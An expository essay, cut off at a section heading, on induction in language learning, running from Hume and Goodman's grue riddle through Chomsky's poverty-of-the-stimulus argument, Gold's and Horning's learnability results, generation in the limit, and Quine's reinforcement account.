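# The problem of induction in language acquisition, and whether any learner implements a theory of induction

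## What is the problem of induction, and how does learning a language raise it?

Induction means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the finite evidence for it. A person who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did is reasoning inductively, and so is a doctor who expects a drug to help new patients because it helped the patients in a trial. An inductive conclusion can be false even if all the evidence for it is true. Deduction does not carry this risk. If all men are mortal and Bob is a man, then Bob is mortal. The oldest form of the problem of induction is to explain what justifies inductive conclusions. A later form is to explain why people draw the conclusion they do when their evidence fits many others equally well.

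Every child who learns a language goes beyond finite evidence in this way. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, collect estimates that a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. Yet the language the child ends up knowing has no longest sentence, since a speaker can always add another relative clause. Countless sets of rules fit the sentences the child has heard but differ on the sentences the child hasn't. Philosophers call it underdetermination when incompatible hypotheses fit all the evidence. The problem extends well beyond grammar. Perfors, in *Induction in Language Learning*, holds that children must learn nearly every aspect of their language by induction, including speech sounds and word meanings. Since the 1960s, much of the argument about how they do this has concerned the linguist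 Noam Chomsky's claim that children have innate constraints specific to language.

### Hume and Goodman

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and, more briefly, in his *Enquiry* of 1748. Hume asked what reasoning leads someone who sees gunpowder to expect an explosion. Past explosions are part of the answer, but they involved other gunpowder, so the reasoner also needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this premise the Uniformity Principle and reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma about how anyone could support it.

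Hume argued that neither of two kinds of argument can establish the Uniformity Principle. A proof like those in geometry establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's loaf will look like every other loaf and poison whoever eats it. An argument from experience, that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, infers unobserved cases from observed ones and so assumes the principle. Hume saw no other kind of argument, and concluded that people do not get from what they have observed to what they have not by reasoning. As Henderson points out, the further conclusion that inductive inferences are unjustified requires the extra premise that only a chain of reasoning could justify them. Many replies to Hume attack that premise, and some recent commentators doubt that Hume himself drew the further conclusion.

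Hume argued that we form expectations from experience through custom, or habit, rather than reasoning. A person who has often found flame together with heat comes to expect heat on seeing flame, and can't avoid this any more than they can avoid feeling love when they receive benefits. This psychological account explains where the expectation comes from, but critics complained that it does not address whether the expectation is legitimate.

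The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the complaint was misplaced. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) argued that Hume's real fault was imprecision, because experience contains many regularities and only some of them produce habits of expectation. The book grew out of lectures he gave in London in 1953, and one of his examples was the lecture itself. Everything his audience had heard him say came before the lecture's final sentence, but nobody expected everything he said later to come before it too.

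His best-known example uses an invented colour word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations that support "all emeralds are green" fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for emeralds first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Everyone expects green. Goodman's riddle is to say what distinguishes the regularities that support predictions from those that do not. Appealing to past regularity does not help because, as he wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere."

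Which predicate looks contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Our definition of *grue* mentions a date because we start with *green* and *blue*. Suppose a speaker grew up instead with *grue* and *bleen* as basic words, where *bleen* applies to things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. That speaker would have to define our *green* as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so the definition of *green* would be the one that mentions a date.

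Goodman's own solution was that the line between good and bad predictions depends on linguistic practice, meaning the words people have used in the past to describe and predict the world. Even if this works for emeralds, it is hard to see how it could help a child who has no linguistic practice yet. W. V. O. Quine's answer at least avoids this difficulty, because it starts from standards of similarity that the child already has.

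Induction raises a question of justification, about what makes it right to project one pattern and wrong to project another, and a factual question, about what makes a given learner project the pattern it does. Goodman denied that there is a sharp line between the two, since in his view people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. Still, research on language acquisition is overwhelmingly about the factual question, because a child who generalises from English sentences in an unusual way need not have reasoned badly. The child has acquired a grammar that differs from the neighbours' grammar, which is the only standard of correctness. Researchers can also find out how children choose without answering Hume. The question of justification becomes relevant again when someone proposes a general theory of induction, a specification of which conclusions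 to draw, and how strongly, from which finite evidence. Proponents of such a theory usually want it to prescribe how learners ought to choose as well as describe how some of them do.

### The riddle in English questions

Chomsky's standard example concerns yes-no questions. English speakers form these by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *is*, *can* or *will*, to the front of the sentence, so "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" (In this debate, *is* usually counts as an auxiliary even when it is the only verb in its clause.) Suppose a child has heard many such pairs and has to work out the rule. One candidate is to move the first auxiliary in the statement. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same result for "The man is happy" because it has only one auxiliary.

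The statement "The (1) man (2) who (3) is (4) tall (5) is (6) happy (7)" has two auxiliaries, words 4 and 6. The first-auxiliary rule moves word 4 and produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker accepts. Applying the main-clause rule requires first grouping words 1 to 5 as the subject. The *is* at word 4 belongs to the relative clause inside that subject, so the rule moves word 6 and produces the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?" Counting words cannot replace this grouping, because a subject can be any length. For example, "the man who is taller than the man who is short" is still one subject. Linguists call the English rule structure-dependent because it applies to nested groups of words rather than to the order of words alone.

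The child has many more rules to choose from than these two. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) lists others that fit the simple cases, some of them deliberately silly.

| Rule | From "The man is happy" | From "The man who is tall is happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Is the man happy? | Is the man who tall is happy? (not English) |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | Is the man happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
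| Move the last auxiliary | Is the man happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| Move any auxiliary | Is the man happy? | Either of the above |
| Move the auxiliary whose position is a prime number | Is the man happy? | No question at all (4 and 6 are not prime) |

This is Goodman's riddle applied to sentences instead of emeralds. Every simple question the child has heard fits both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule, just as every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Statements with an auxiliary inside the subject correspond to emeralds first observed after *t*, because these are the cases where the competing hypotheses differ. Hearing another million simple questions would not help the child choose between the rules, just as observing another million emeralds before *t* would not help us choose between green and grue.

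The parallel is imperfect, though, because the hypothesis about emeralds that strikes everyone as contrived is wrong, whereas the more elaborate rule for forming questions is right and the one that seems easiest to state is wrong. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, argue from the premise that the correct principles of a language need not be simpler or more natural than their rivals, so a learner cannot find them by picking the simplest. One may doubt how much this premise supports, since the example of *bleen* shows that simplicity depends on the terms in which a hypothesis is stated. For a learner that already represents sentences as nested groups, "move the main-clause auxiliary" may well be the shorter instruction.

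The other difference is that *t* lies in the future, whereas a child may already have heard a sentence that decides between the two rules. Even so, a child who hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" can discard the first-auxiliary rule but not the rule that any auxiliary can move. Nor can the child discard the last-auxiliary rule, which fails only on statements like "The man is sure that she is tall". Learning that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is not English would refute the any-auxiliary rule directly, but children mostly get positive evidence, that is, examples of sentences in the language without labelled examples of what is not in it. E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem gives precise limits on what a learner can learn from such examples.

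### What the learner brings

If the data fit the rules equally well and the child still ends up with one of them, the cause is an *inductive bias*, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit equally well. The term does not imply error. A bias can limit the learner's *hypothesis class*, the set of generalisations it is able to reach. For example, a child who could not formulate a rule in terms of word order would never try the first-auxiliary rule. A bias can also rank hypotheses within the class, so that the learner could arrive at the first-auxiliary rule but tries the main-clause rule first.

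A *prior* is a ranking with numbers, a probability for each hypothesis before the data arrive. A learner with a prior can revise it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Let D be a stock of simple questions to which both rules give the same probability. Then

P(main-clause rule | D) / P(first-auxiliary rule | D) = P(main-clause rule) / P(first-auxiliary rule)

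and the ratio stays where it started however large D grows. A single deciding sentence is another matter. Under the first-auxiliary rule "Is the man who is tall happy?" has probability zero, or close to zero if the learner allows for slips of the tongue, and the ratio shifts sharply at once.

A bias is *domain-specific* if it serves only language learning, and *domain-general* if it serves many kinds of learning. Either kind may be innate or learned. Perfors describes a shape bias in English-speaking two-year-olds. Told that a speckled, star-shaped toy is a "dax", they extend the word to a plain star but not to a speckled cone. This bias guides word learning, but it matches a regularity in the vocabulary they already have, so they may well have learned it. Laurence and Margolis note that innate traits need not be present at birth, since teeth and puberty come later. Dupre, in *Innateness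 and Language*, counts a trait as innate to the extent that its structure does not come from the creature's interaction with the environment it perceives.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Chomsky argues that children's evidence is too poor to determine the grammar they acquire, so innate constraints specific to language must make up the difference. Dupre's version of the argument is the most useful here because it separates two steps that others treat as one. With question formation as the example, it goes as follows.

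1. Children acquire a certain piece of knowledge: English questions front the main-clause auxiliary.
2. Their data consist of the utterances they hear, perhaps with some information about the setting.
3. They have a set of domain-general learning mechanisms, such as statistical inference.
4. Those mechanisms, working on those data, could not yield that knowledge.
5. So something innate contributes to it. (This is an intermediate conclusion.)
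6. What contributes is specific to language.
7. So children have innate, language-specific equipment for acquiring their language.

Underdetermination establishes fewer of these steps than people often suppose. By definition, a child who has heard only simple questions and settles on the main-clause rule has an inductive bias, and no party to the dispute denies this. Laurence and Margolis quote both Quine and Chomsky as granting that any learner needs innate structure. Step 5 is a stronger claim, because step 4 rules out the general mechanisms named in step 3 as the source of the bias. Step 4 therefore depends on that list being complete, and an unlisted domain-general procedure that prefers the main-clause rule would refute it.

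Step 6 moves from "some constraint is needed" to "the constraint is specific to language". It is a separate premise and does not follow from the earlier steps, though in some versions of the argument it is hard to see. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) reconstruct the argument as a choice between two options, learning from data by general methods or learning with the help of inborn linguistic information. If these are the only options, refuting the first proves the second, and no separate argument is needed to show that the constraint is specific to language. Pullum and Scholz say that they grant the dichotomy for the sake of argument and that it may be false.

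Question formation, the most famous case, clearly illustrates the need for a bias, but it is rather weak direct evidence for step 6, the claim that the bias belongs to language alone. The main-clause rule mentions main clauses and auxiliaries, which look like purely linguistic notions. Laurence and Margolis stress how little surface evidence a child has that the *is* of "he is sleeping" and the *is* of "he is sleepy" are different sorts of verb. Yet the correct rule differs from the first-auxiliary rule in being sensitive to nested groups, and Dupre allows that this sensitivity might have analogues outside language. Other examples support the nativist better. No English speaker forms "What will Selim sell and his bike?" from "Selim will sell his car and his bike", and it is difficult to think of anything else in human cognition that resembles this ban.

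### How often do children hear the deciding sentences?

Step 4 depends partly on what children hear, which for a long time nobody counted. Chomsky asserted that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering the relevant evidence. Pullum and Scholz searched a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text and found that the fifteenth question was a deciding sentence ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"). In one recording of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina, they found three, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" They estimated that about 1 per cent of questions are deciding sentences. They then applied this estimate to the least talkative homes in a study of American families, where a child hears some 10 million words by the age of three. If utterances average four words and 30 per cent of them are questions, the child hears about 750,000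 questions, of which 7,500 are deciding ones. If the 1 per cent estimate is ten times too high, the child still hears 750 deciding questions.

Geoffrey Sampson shares their scepticism about the argument, but his result is more favourable to it. In *Exploring the richness of the stimulus* (2002), he searched 4.2 million words of everyday British conversation and found no yes-no questions of the form "Is the man who is tall happy?" He found 22 yes-no questions that began with an *if*-clause ("If I can eat them all tonight can I have them?"), which also count against the first-auxiliary rule if the learner treats the whole string as one sentence. Sampson explains the gap by saying that speakers avoid the construction. According to him, people say "Is he happy, the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse?" in conversation and pick up the other form from written English, where it is common.

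Legate and Yang replied with full counts of what adults said to two children, Nina and Adam. Nina's recordings contain 46,499 sentences, of which 20,651 are questions. None of these is a deciding yes-no question, and 14 are deciding *wh*-questions, of the "Where's the other dolly" type. Adam's recordings contain 20,372 sentences and 8,889 questions, with no deciding yes-no questions and 4 deciding *wh*-questions. Deciding questions are therefore 0.068 per cent of all questions in Nina's recordings and 0.045 per cent in Adam's.

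To judge whether that is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three, and linguists have argued that they learn this from sentences with an empty *there*, such as "there is a man outside". These make up about 1.2 per cent of adult sentences. Measured the same way, as a share of sentences, Nina's deciding questions make up 0.03 per cent, about one-fortieth as much. Legate and Yang conclude that children cannot be learning the rule from such evidence.

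The two sides are closer on the numbers than their tone suggests. At Nina's rate, a child who hears Pullum and Scholz's 750,000 questions by the age of three hears about 500 that decide between the rules; at Adam's rate, it is about 340. Both figures are fairly close to the 750 that Pullum and Scholz offered as their pessimistic case. The two sides disagree mainly over how many a child needs. Legate and Yang think that in any adequate model of acquisition, two such choices made at the same age must rest on similarly frequent evidence. That seems too strong. A learner whose prior favours the main-clause rule needs less evidence for it than for a choice between equally likely options, and that bias could be innate and linguistic or could have another source. More recently, Yang and colleagues put the share of direct evidence at 0.22 per cent, which is higher than the earlier counts, but their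 training text mixes speech to children with film subtitles and simple written prose.

There is also some doubt about what children know, and when. The main evidence is a 1987 experiment in which Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged between three and nearly six ask a doll questions ("Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy"). The children made mistakes, such as "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but never the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Sampson suspects that the set-up coached them into a bookish construction, since Crain and Nakayama mention none of the forms that people use in conversation. He also noted an adult asking "Am what I doing is worthwhile?" One slip proves little, but Pullum and Scholz observe that if questions that distinguish the rules really are so rare, a few adults could have the wrong rule and nobody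 would notice.

All these counts concern direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction at issue. Pullum and Scholz do not challenge the assumption that a learner without innate linguistic knowledge needs such evidence, which may be the weakest part of step 4. A child can notice in ordinary statements that "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit, because it appears wherever "the man" does and "he" can replace all of it. This is indirect evidence for a rule that treats the subject as one unit, and it is plentiful. Yang and colleagues test whether a learner can use indirect evidence to form questions correctly by varying how much direct evidence neural networks receive in training.

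## What can be learned from example sentences alone?

Counts of the questions that decide between rules are relevant to only a few rules for one construction. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a more general problem. Suppose a learner knows which languages are possible and hears only sentences from one of them. For which sets of possible languages could even the cleverest learner work out which one it is hearing?

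### Gold's model

In Gold's model a language is a set of strings, and the learner's hypothesis class is a set of such languages. Someone picks a target language from the class and presents a *text* for it, an endless sequence of its sentences in any order. Sentences can repeat, but each must appear at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language. The learner succeeds on the text if, from some point on, every guess is the target language. Gold called this *identification in the limit*. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and it need not know when its guesses have stopped changing. To learn a class, a learner has to succeed on every text for every language in it. Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that the learner can be any function from finite sequences of sentences to guesses, so nothing limits its memory or computing power.

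Some infinite classes of languages are easy to learn in this sense. One is the class of all finite languages. After each sentence, the learner can guess that the language consists of exactly the sentences heard so far. Because the language is finite, the learner eventually hears every sentence in it, and from then on the guess is right.

Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to this class makes it unlearnable. Let the infinite language, L∞, consist of "The man is happy", "The man is very happy", "The man is very very happy" and so on. Let L0 contain only the first of these sentences, L1 the first two, L2 the first three, and so on. These smaller languages are all finite, so the class already contains them. For any learner, we can build a text as follows.

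1. Repeat "The man is happy" until the learner guesses L0.
2. Add "The man is very happy" and repeat the two sentences until the learner guesses L1.
3. Carry on in this way, adding the next longer sentence each time the learner catches up.

If the learner gets stuck and never guesses, say, L7, the text repeats the eight sentences of L7 forever. It is then a text for L7, and the learner has failed to learn that language. If the learner never gets stuck, every sentence of L∞ eventually appears, so this is a text for L∞. But the learner's guesses keep moving through L0, L1, L2 and so on without settling, so it has failed to learn L∞. Every learner fails on some text, though different learners may require different texts.

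The proof needs only an endless chain of languages, each inside the next, and one further language that collects all their sentences. Many familiar classes contain such languages. The regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, include every finite language and L∞, so no learner can identify the class from text. The same is true of larger classes, such as the context-free languages. In his abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold contrasts a text with an *informant*, a source that presents strings and labels each as in or out of the language. From an informant, a learner can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class again.

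The difficulty of learning a class of languages in Gold's sense comes from how the languages overlap. Johnson found that several authors had misidentified this difficulty. Elman and colleagues, for instance, suggested in 1996 that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense. But a class whose only member is English is learnable, however intricate English may be, because the learner can always guess English. Having infinitely many candidates doesn't prevent learning either, since an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence.

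### Angluin's condition

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which classes are learnable. Each language L in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of its sentences such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

In words, no candidate strictly inside L contains the whole tell-tale. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states this kind of equivalence for *countable* collections, whose members can be numbered L1, L2, L3 and so on, and for learners without computational limits. For learners that are algorithms, Angluin also required a procedure that lists the sentences of each tell-tale.

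Tell-tales are enough because the learner can go down the numbered list and guess the first language that contains everything heard so far and whose tell-tale has already been heard in full. A wrong language earlier in the list cannot block the target forever. If it lacks some sentence of the target, the learner eventually hears that sentence and rules the language out. If it contains the whole target and more, its tell-tale includes a sentence outside the target, which the learner never hears. L∞, however, has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences has a longest member and therefore fits inside some Ln.

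No amount of correct English refutes the rule that any auxiliary can move, but a class containing only English and the larger language this rule produces is still learnable. The tell-tale of the larger language is "Is the man who tall is happy?", so a learner biased towards the smaller language succeeds by guessing English unless it hears that sentence. If a class violates Angluin's condition, no ranking of the hypotheses makes it learnable, and the only remedy within Gold's model is a smaller class.

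### From the theorem to innate grammar

Many people have read Gold's theorem as support for innate, language-specific knowledge. In *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, Clark and Lappin (2011) connect such readings with the version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that starts from a choice between domain-general learning and strong biases specific to language. Pullum and Scholz granted that choice only for the sake of argument, and Gold's theorem does not establish it. If children identify languages in Gold's sense, their hypothesis class must meet Angluin's condition. But as Johnson points out, nothing in the model corresponds to innateness. The model also doesn't distinguish a restriction on grammars from a restriction on all kinds of hypotheses.

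Some of the empiricist replies don't work either. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as evidence against the rule behind them. Fiona Cowie suggested that children have general preferences among hypotheses. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every learner, including those that notice missing sentences or prefer simple grammars, so neither proposal makes the classes Gold proved unlearnable learnable.

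Johnson argues that identification in the limit is a poor model of what children do. Children only have to learn from normal speech, whereas Gold's learner must cope with every possible text, including one that repeats "The man is happy" ten million times before anything else. Children may also end up with a grammar that is only close to their parents'. Gold's criterion is too lenient about time, however, because the learner can take any finite amount. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. If two languages overlap, no learner can guarantee success on every text for them within that number of sentences, or any other fixed number, because a text could begin with that many sentences from the overlap.

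So anyone who argues from Gold's theorem to innate grammar has to say whether "learnable" means learnable from ordinary speech or from all texts. Children plainly do acquire languages from ordinary speech, but the theorem is about all texts, and nobody has shown that children could learn from all texts. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, which doesn't stop people from building calculators. This seems right as an answer to the nativist argument. It also leaves room for Prinz's idea, because noticing what is missing may work well on ordinary speech.

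### When absence counts as evidence

Suppose language A has 10 sentences, all equally likely, and language B has the same 10 and 90 more, again all equally likely. A learner hears five sentences drawn at random, and all five belong to A. Both languages allow this, and in Gold's model that is as much as one can say. But under A each sentence had probability 1/10, and under B it had probability 1/100, so

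P(data | A) / P(data | B) = (1/10)⁵ / (1/100)⁵ = 100,000

The five sentences favour A by 100,000 to 1, although all of them are consistent with B. If B were the target, it would be a remarkable coincidence that none of the other 90 sentences had appeared. Each further sentence from A multiplies the ratio by ten. Even a learner who began by thinking B a million times more probable would favour A after seven sentences in total.

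The same reasoning can count against the any-auxiliary rule. If a grammar with this rule produces the incorrect form in half of all deciding questions, then ten deciding questions, all in the correct form, favour the main-clause rule by 1,024 to 1. The strength of the evidence from missing errors depends heavily on how often the rival grammar would produce them. If it would do so only 1 per cent of the time, the 500 or so deciding questions that a child might hear by the age of three, all in the correct form, favour the main-clause rule by only about 150 to 1.

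Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, turned this reasoning into a general result. His hypotheses are stochastic grammars, which attach a probability to each choice of rule and so give every sentence a probability. There is a countable list of them, with a prior for each. (Horning owed part of this approach to Ray Solomonoff, who had proposed a general method for predicting sequences.) The learner receives sentences drawn independently from the target grammar and guesses the grammar G with the largest value of

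P(G) × P(sample | G)

The search is finite at every step because the second factor never exceeds 1, so a grammar's product can't be larger than its prior. If the list runs roughly from the most probable grammar to the least, the learner can stop once all the remaining priors are smaller than the best product so far.

Horning proved that the probability of a wrong guess falls towards zero as the sample grows. If several grammars give every sentence the same probability, the right guess is the one with the highest prior. Inaccurate priors only delay the learner, as long as every grammar on the list has a prior above zero. The result covers context-free grammars, which Gold's learner cannot identify from text. The two results are compatible because Gold required success on every text, while Horning allows failure on a set of texts whose total probability is negligible.

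One of his examples shows the two factors at work. The sample has ten strings of the letters *a* and *b*, 32 letters in all:

b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa, aabb

Horning compares a grammar that allows every string of *a*s and *b*s with a slightly longer one that allows only strings with an even number of *a*s. His prior makes the permissive grammar 2⁸, or 256, times as probable at the start because it is shorter. But the permissive grammar has four options at each letter and the stricter one has only three, so the sample is (4/3)³², or almost 10,000, times as probable under the stricter grammar. With the sample taken into account, the stricter grammar is about 39 times as probable. (Horning gets 44 because he rounds a logarithm.) The learner has no labelled examples of incorrect strings, but the absence of strings with an odd number of *a*s is evidence for the stricter grammar.

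Horning's learner succeeds because its hypotheses include expectations about how often people use each kind of sentence, not just because the sentences it receives are random. *Learning from Random Text* compares two ways of adding probability to Gold's model. If the distribution of sentences for each language is fixed in advance, a learner can identify every recursively enumerable language (every language whose sentences a computer program can list). If the learner must succeed whatever distribution the sentences come from, the results stay close to Gold's.

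A child might well have such expectations, but two of Horning's other assumptions are far from realistic for any child. One is that each sentence is drawn independently. Horning himself identified this as the strong condition, though he added that stable long-run frequencies would be enough. The other is that the learner can search through a large number of grammars. For a grammar as small as the even-*a* one, he estimated that the learner must consider several hundred to a few thousand candidates, and the number grows exponentially with the grammar's complexity.

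### Generating without identifying

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's worst-case texts but changed the task from naming the language to generating new strings from it. The learner produces a string after each sentence, and it succeeds if, from some finite point on, every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared in the text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. The languages must be infinite because a finite one would run out of new strings. The algorithm needs no probabilities, but it must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language in the collection.

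An example with numbers in place of sentences shows that a learner can generate correctly without being able to identify the target. Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all whole numbers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all whole numbers". This is another endless chain plus its union, so Gold's trap works and no learner can always identify the target. But generating is easy. The learner can always produce a number one larger than the largest so far, which is in every candidate that fits the examples, so it doesn't need to find out where the numbers start.

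The general case is harder because a learner that generates from the first language on the list that fits the text may go on producing invalid strings forever. If that language contains the target and more, nothing in the text will ever refute it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by using what they call *critical* languages. A language is critical at a given step if it contains every string heard so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them all.

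1. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so. Only finitely many languages precede it. Each of those that does not contain the whole target lacks some target sentence, and the text eventually includes that sentence.
2. Critical languages are nested. By definition, each one lies inside all the critical languages before it.
3. After *t* sentences, the learner looks at the first *t* languages and generates from the last critical one. Once *t* is large enough for the target to be among them and critical, this last language is either the target or a part of it, so every string in it is valid.

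The learner never discovers which critical language is the target, and does not need to.

The results so far differ in what they assume about the hypothesis class, about the text and about success.

| Result | Hypothesis class | How sentences arrive | What the learner must do | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold 1967 | Every finite language and at least one infinite one | In any order, each at least once | Settle on the exact language | No |
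| Angluin 1980 | A countable list of languages | As in Gold | As in Gold | Only if every language has a tell-tale |
| Horning 1969 | A countable list of stochastic grammars, with a prior | As random draws from the target grammar | Guess the target with probability approaching 1 | Yes |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan 2024 | Any countable list of infinite languages | As in Gold | Eventually produce only new, valid strings | Yes |

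In every row, the target is on the list from the start. The list can be broad enough to include all infinite context-free languages, but none of these results explains how a learner gets it.

The theorem about generation also does not remove Gold's problem for children. A child who avoided every question with a relative clause in its subject could ask valid questions forever without choosing between the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule. But English speakers also reject "Is the man who tall is happy?" when they hear it, and a learner that can only generate cannot judge strings it did not produce. Fluent output is therefore weaker evidence than one might assume that a speaker has identified a grammar.

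### Validity and breadth

The learner in the number example never produces anything smaller than the numbers it has heard. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a similar weakness, because it keeps switching to smaller languages to avoid invalid strings and may end up generating only a small part of the target. They compared this with *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and compared the opposite error, producing strings outside the target, with hallucination. (In this literature the word means an invalid string, not necessarily a false statement.) They left open whether a learner must give up breadth to achieve validity.

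Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), found that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can produce the entire rest of the language if the text stops at some finite point. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) asked instead how large a share of the language a learner can produce. They put the strings of the target language in a fixed order and considered the fraction of the first N that the learner ever produces. The *lower density* is the limit inferior of this fraction as N grows, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The 2024 algorithm can have a lower density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm whose lower density always stays above 1/8.

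Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the figure to 1/2, which is the best possible. Even a learner that knows the target can do no better in general, because about half of the strings can appear in the text before the learner produces them. The paper also drops Gold's particularly unrealistic requirement that every sentence eventually appear in the text. When the text covers only an infinite part of the target, valid generation is still possible for every countable collection, and if that part has lower density α, the learner can achieve at least α/2. In one example, each candidate language contains all the natural numbers except one. If the missing number is odd and the text includes only even numbers, the learner can never tell which number is missing. But if it always produces a number larger than any so far,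 its numbers will eventually all be larger than the missing one.

Work in 2026 has made the trade-off look worse. A string counts toward density no matter how late the learner produces it. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires strings to arrive in time, and shows that a learner that never produces invalid strings then cannot in general achieve breadth. Allowing a few invalid strings makes breadth achievable again. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every permitted rate of invalid strings and every level of density, there is a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but no stricter one.

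A generator that covers half of all sentences might still neglect whole topics or styles. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. When the strings lie along a single line, some countable collections force this local coverage down to zero, although one learner can still achieve the best possible value for every target at once. When the strings vary along two or more dimensions, doing as well as possible on one target can require doing worse on another, so the designer has to decide which languages matter more.

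These results about breadth all assume a countable list of languages. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) drops that assumption and gives a condition for when generation is possible in any family of infinite languages. Some families fail it, such as the family of all infinite sets of strings. Each time the learner produces a new string, an adversary can permanently exclude it from the text and present a different one. The strings in the text form an infinite set, so they are a possible language, but the learner never produces a new member of it.

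## How did Quine explain what a child learns, and what did Chomsky object?

Gold's and Horning's learners start with a list of candidate languages, and neither theorem explains where a child would get one. W. V. O. Quine tried to do without the list. On his account, a child begins with a tendency to treat some stimulations as more alike than others. The child then learns to speak as other people reward what it says on suitable occasions and discourage it on unsuitable ones. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) took this mechanism largely from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose book on language Chomsky had attacked in a review the year before.

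Chomsky was familiar with Quine's kind of philosophy. He had studied with Goodman, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, he applied to Harvard largely because Quine's work interested him. In 1968 he published "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" in the journal *Synthese*. Quine answered in the same volume, in *Replies* (1968), mostly by protesting that Chomsky had misread him. The protest is fair in several places, but in others Quine escapes the objection by making his account so general that it no longer predicts which rule a child will learn. (Chomsky's wording below is as Quine quotes it.)

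### Learning by reward

In Quine's account, a babbling baby happens to say something like "Mama" just as its mother's face appears. The pleased mother rewards it, so the face becomes more likely to elicit the word next time. If there was also a breeze, the child will at first have some tendency to say "Mama" at breezes too, but that tendency dies out because nobody rewards it. The child also heard the word as it spoke, so it gains some tendency to say "Mama" on hearing "Mama". People keep rewarding this tendency because everyone applauds a child who seems to mimic. Once children can mimic, they no longer have to wait for a lucky babble to learn a word. Quine knew that Skinner had critics and cited Chomsky among them. He claimed only that this description is substantially true of a good part of the earliest word learning.

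A child who learns "red" this way has better evidence than Gold's learner gets from a text. When the child says "red" while looking at something yellow, an adult disapproves, which in effect gives the child a labelled example of where the word does not apply. Quine allowed that the only reward may be hearing other people use the word the same way, which is closer to Gold's situation. Social pressure can also override the generalisation a learner would find easiest. From most positions, a square tile projects a lopsided quadrilateral onto the retina. A simpler rule would be to say "square" only when the projection is square, but then people standing in different places would rarely agree, so the child ends up with the rule everyone else uses.

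People who use a word in the same way may still differ in how they decide when it applies. Quine imagined a red-green colour-blind man who has painstakingly learned to call the right things red from their brightness, shape and setting. He calls blossoms red but not leaves, and calls lobsters red only after they are boiled.

Quine thought that children learn one-word sentences, such as "Red" and "Mama", and some longer sentences as single units. But he thought they build most sentences from parts, by analogy with sentences in which they have encountered those parts. A child who can use "foot", "hand" and "My foot hurts" might say "My hand hurts" without having heard it. Quine called this analogical substitution, or synthesis.

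A speaker with only these two methods could do little more than report what is in front of them, so Quine added associations between sentences. For example, a chemist mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says "There was copper in it." The tint elicits this sentence only because the chemist has learned others, such as "Copper oxide is green", and most of the steps in between go unspoken. Quine held that all such connections, including those we call logical or causal, must ultimately come from conditioning in which sentences are both the stimuli and the responses.

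### How to measure a quality space

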